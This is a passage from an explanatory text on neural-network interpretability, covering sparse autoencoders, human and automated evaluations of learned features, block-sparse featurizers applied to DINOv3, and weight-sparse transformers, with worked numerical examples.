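Here wᵢ is a list of weights, one for each neuron in the layer, cᵢ is a constant, and b is a vector that the program subtracts from all activations. The ReLU allows most directions to be completely absent.

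The second half, the decoder, adds the directions together in those amounts:

x' = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Each direction dᵢ has length 1. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, constants and directions to reduce

L = ‖x − x'‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Neither term involves labels. The first is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original activations and the rewritten ones. The second encourages sparsity by adding a penalty of λ times the total amount of all directions used.

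Suppose a layer has two neurons, b is zero, and training has produced these three directions:

| | Encoder weights | Constant | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | (1, −0.75) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Wheel | (−1.33, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Ear | (2.5, 2.5) | −2.5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

A picture of an ear gives the activations (0.6, 0.8). The encoder's totals are 0 for tail, 0 for wheel and 1 for ear, so the decoder returns (0.6, 0.8) exactly. But 0.6 of the tail direction plus 0.8 of the wheel direction would also give (0.6, 0.8), with no ear. The sparsity term makes the loss lower for the ear than for this mixture. If λ is 0.1, the term adds 0.10 to the loss for one unit of ear and 0.14 for the mixture of tail and wheel.

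The encoder also works for a tail alone or a wheel alone. If both are present, the activations are (1, 1), and the encoder wrongly outputs 0.25 of tail and 2.5 of ear. As in the example with five features in two dimensions, the method relies on features rarely occurring together.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate each amount. If a single direction has a true amount of 1 and the autoencoder's estimate is f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, or 0.95 when λ = 0.1. Many later versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest amounts.

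### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, applied this method to a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations, with lists of 512 to 131,072 directions, and focused on one with 4,096. They argue that a typical direction on this list is interpretable, which was far from true of the neurons.

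The autoencoder learns only from the activations, so each direction's effect on the model's output is a separate check on what that direction means. If a direction that seemed to mean "tail" also raised the squirrel score, that would be some evidence for the name.

Bricken and colleagues found no single satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working. A low loss shows that the autoencoder can rebuild the activations from a few directions, but those directions could still mean nothing to people.

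### A test on people

In the 2023 study, one author rated 162 neurons and learned features. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on ResNet-50 and VGG16 in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024). They recruited 481 people online and analysed the answers of 392.

The researchers compared each of 80 neurons per network with a learned direction. To find that direction, they took the 300 pictures that activated the neuron most, used CRAFT to learn ten directions from the layer's activations on those pictures, and kept the one that was most often the strongest. The learned directions all came from CRAFT, so the study did not test sparse autoencoders.

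In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron or direction, nine that did not, and two new pictures. The participant had to choose the new picture that belonged with the first nine. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

In the first version of the test, if all the strong pictures showed fish and all the weak ones showed monkeys, people could answer correctly without noticing any particular pattern. To prevent this, in the second and third versions the researchers chose weak pictures that showed similar things to the strong ones.

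| | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first version | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, similar things in both sets | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar things in both sets | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If we assume that people either recognised the pattern or guessed, they recognised it in about 52% of the ResNet-50 trials with neurons and 70% of those with learned directions. For VGG16, the figures were 54% and 63%. Learned directions were clearly easier to interpret, although people could make sense of many neurons. Results for learned directions also improved in deeper layers, where we would expect a tail detector.

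The directions were about as important to the networks' decisions as the neurons. But the test used only pictures with strong responses, so it gives little evidence about weaker responses. Colin and colleagues also say their control for similar things worked only partly, and that future studies should learn directions from a whole layer's activations instead of starting from single neurons.

People found ResNet-50 easier to interpret than VGG16 when they judged directions, but not when they judged neurons. ResNet-50's directions were spread over more neurons, which the paper takes as a sign of greater superposition. This evidence is suggestive at best, because directions can be spread over many neurons and still be perpendicular to each other.

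### Untrained networks also score well

Testing people is slow, so most studies of sparse autoencoders use automatic scores. In a common procedure, a language model describes a feature, as in the 2023 project on GPT-2 XL. It then receives passages with some words marked and uses the description to predict whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on language models that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers. Autoencoders trained on the randomized models often had scores and reconstruction measures close to those for the trained models.

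One likely reason is that every "squirrel" still enters a random network as the same list of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "squirrel" and a language model can describe it accurately. In a control, the researchers gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

Another measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones, so Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. A feature that responds only to "squirrel" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as we would expect if features become more abstract, but features in the random models continued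 to respond mostly to single words.

Other evidence supports the method. Bricken and colleagues found that scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap between trained and random models when the models were small. Earlier work on networks trained on chess games found much more meaningful structure in them than in random networks. Still, a good description of a feature doesn't show that training produced it. An untrained image network presumably passes on simple patterns such as colour, so a feature named "reddish-brown" would need comparison with an untrained network even more than one named "bushy tail".

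### Different runs, different lists

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, call it a big problem that two autoencoders differing only in their random starting weights can learn significantly different features.

This makes it risky to treat a list of features as an inventory of what the network contains. One run might produce a single direction for bushy tails, and another separate directions for tails on the left and right. We couldn't tell from either list alone which division, if any, the network uses. However, Bricken and colleagues found similar features in different models, which suggests to them that features exist beyond any one model. Both findings could be true if some features turn up reliably and others depend on the run.

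### Practical tasks

Google DeepMind reported weak results in 2025 from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. This is less surprising when the task is to detect something we can already label. With 1,000 pictures marked "tail" or "no tail", we can train a probe directly on the layer's activations. The probe can then use information that a detector built from autoencoder features would lose because the reconstruction left it out.

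The advantage of an autoencoder is that it can suggest features nobody had thought to label. Ordinary neurons are an alternative even for this purpose, since Arora and colleagues found that circuits in language models were just as compact when made of neurons as when made of autoencoder features.

### When one direction isn't enough

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a single number, which can indicate how strongly a tail is present but not which way it points. Some features seem to need more than one number. Jerpelea and Ananthram give the example of the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

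Suppose a network represents the angle of a squirrel's tail, θ, as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. An autoencoder can use only positive amounts of each direction, so it would have to cover the circle with many directions, each for a narrow range of angles. If it had four directions, 90° apart, and used only the nearest one, it would lose half the squared length of a point halfway between two of them. With twelve evenly spaced directions, the worst loss would be about 7%. We would then have twelve features, such as "tail pointing up" and "tail pointing up and slightly left", and would have to notice that they all describe the tail's angle.

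This may also help explain why different runs give different results. A second run could place all twelve directions 15° further around the circle and do just as well, while sharing none of them with the first.

### Blocks instead of directions

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative called the block-sparse featurizer, which groups directions into blocks. For each input, it keeps the k most active blocks and sets the rest to zero. Within each active block, it can use any combination of the directions, in positive or negative amounts.

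Each block therefore gives both the strength of a feature and the amount along each of the block's directions. Suppose a block has three directions, and a picture of one squirrel gives the amounts (3, 4, 0) while a picture of another gives (5, 0, 0). The first vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the second also has length 5, so the feature is equally strong in both pictures. The individual amounts differ, which might mean that one tail points up and the other to the side.

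To test the method, Fel and colleagues made artificial activations by adding together points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Blocks recovered 93–97% of the variation in each shape on average, compared with about 53% for an autoencoder. In a similar test by Jerpelea and Ananthram with 128 shapes, half of them straight lines, blocks recovered 77% and an autoencoder 36%. Grouping the autoencoder's directions after training raised its figure to as much as 65%.

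Their results also show that blocks don't remove the old problems. Some curved shapes were split between two blocks, and which ones depended on the random start. A new rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of shapes recovered well from 77% to 90%. In real image networks, most features were still split among several blocks.

### Two to four dimensions

Fel and colleagues then trained their method on DINOv3, a large image network. To compare blocks with single directions, they calculated how many bits it takes to describe the network's activations to a given accuracy. Some of those bits identify what is active. Picking out 10 active blocks from 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, picking out the 30 active directions individually from 3,000 takes about 239 bits. However, each larger block takes more bits to describe, because the description must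 include an amount for each of its dimensions. The shortest descriptions used blocks with two to four dimensions.

They also measured how much of its space each block used. The measure, called stable rank, is the total variation divided by the variation along the strongest axis. A block that varies by 4, 4 and 2 along its three axes has a stable rank of 10/4 = 2.5, and one that varies along only one axis has a stable rank of 1. The average stable rank levelled off at about three, even when each block had room for 16 dimensions.

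Fel and colleagues conclude that concepts in DINOv3 typically have two to four dimensions. This is the best estimate so far, but it depends on how well the blocks match the concepts. Jerpelea and Ananthram found cases in their artificial data where one block had merged as many as three separate one-dimensional features. Merging features would make the estimate too high, and splitting a feature between blocks would make it too low.

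### The curve detectors again

InceptionV1's ten curve detectors leave gaps between their orientations, and an earlier study with sparse autoencoders found directions that fill some of those gaps. Fel and colleagues found one block that was active for curves at every orientation. They interpret both the neurons and the autoencoder directions as slices of this continuous structure.

As a curve turns through an angle θ, its position in the block is a sum of loops of the form (cos ωθ, sin ωθ), with ω equal to 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first loop goes round once per full turn and accounts for 59% of the variation. The second accounts for 18% and goes round twice, so it has the same value for a curve and for the same curve upside down. The third accounts for 12%. Some neurons respond to a curve at two opposite orientations, and Fel and colleagues attribute this to those neurons taking their input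 from the second loop.

These figures also show that activations with a stable rank of about three can use more than three dimensions. Each loop takes up two dimensions, so the first three loops use six. If the first loop's 59% is split evenly between its two dimensions, each has 29.5%, and the stable rank is 100/29.5, or about 3.4.

Seeing the neurons as slices of one structure is compatible with the earlier work on them. The next layer still receives ten separate activations, and the weights between the neurons still implement a method for detecting curves. But the name "curve at 45 degrees" doesn't describe how that neuron relates to the other nine.

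### A wolf's tail, without labels

*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a Goodfire article by Fel, Kowal and Byun, shows the method on a video of a wolf. Within each of the five blocks that contributed most to the activations, the position shifts smoothly between the tail, ears, face and legs. A network like this might represent "tail" as one region of a feature for animal bodies instead of as a separate feature, so a search for a single tail direction would find only part of it. However, the video is an illustration and doesn't measure how accurately those regions follow the parts of other animals.

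DINOv3 learned without labels, but its activations still distinguish parts of an animal's body. Networks of this family learn partly by making their outputs agree for differently cropped versions of the same photograph. The network that generated kitchens needed no labels to form features for drawing parts, and DINOv3 suggests that labels aren't necessary for detecting parts either.

Labels may matter more for which information a network discards. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve computer models of objects while moving an artificial sun around them. One DINOv3 block varied with how brightly each object was lit, and another with the amount of shadow it cast, whatever the object was. This information would be of little use to a network trained only to tell squirrels from rabbits. But the study doesn't show that labels would have removed it, because DINOv3 also differs from the older classifiers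 in size, design and training data.

Most of this evidence describes how activations vary. To test whether blocks also affect what a network does, Fel and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL, which generates pictures from text. They could make the model draw pretzels twisted and braided in different ways by changing the position within one block. They expect that other kinds of data, such as language and video, will need different methods.

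### Training a network to be readable

Developers could instead try to train a network that doesn't mix features in the first place. Anthropic tried this before turning to autoencoders, by letting very few neurons be active at a time, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

Bricken and colleagues use a small example, adapted here to pictures, to explain why training can give one neuron two meanings. Suppose a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and has to tell apart squirrels, rabbits, foxes and cats, which are equally common. If the neuron is on only for squirrels, the network gets every squirrel right but has to guess among three animals otherwise, for an average error of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for both squirrels and foxes, the network always guesses between two animals, and the average error is ln 2, or 0.69. Training reduces the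 error, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even though superposition is impossible with one neuron.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each correction, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Unlike a concept bottleneck model, this method needs no list of human concepts.

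They compared the sparse models with ordinary ones on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without making the error too high, replacing the removed activations with their averages. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for this task has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

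Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets in 40 pieces of text give an average of 0.05, while one in 10 gives 0.1, so the model can mistake a long list inside another list for a simple one. It did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new mistake is better evidence for this description of the circuit than fitting the examples people used to write it.

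Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights had become readable. They set one weight to zero, found the words where this changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the error is normally 2.00, rises to 2.10 without the weight, and falls to 2.02 with the weight restored under the rule, the rule has recovered 80% of the effect. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

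In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a short rule that passed reliably on new text. In another pair of models with the same design, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. Sparse training helps, but even in the best model most nonzero weights had no such rule.

Gao and colleagues also found that some neurons in the sparse models still had several meanings, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day to understand, and they had picked ones that looked simple. They have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As a possible way around this limit, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with extra layers to translate between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the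 change for the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark.

The biggest drawback of the sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. VGG16 took two to three weeks to train. If sparse image classifiers also needed 100 times as much computing power, one as good as VGG16 would take four to six years to train on the same machine.
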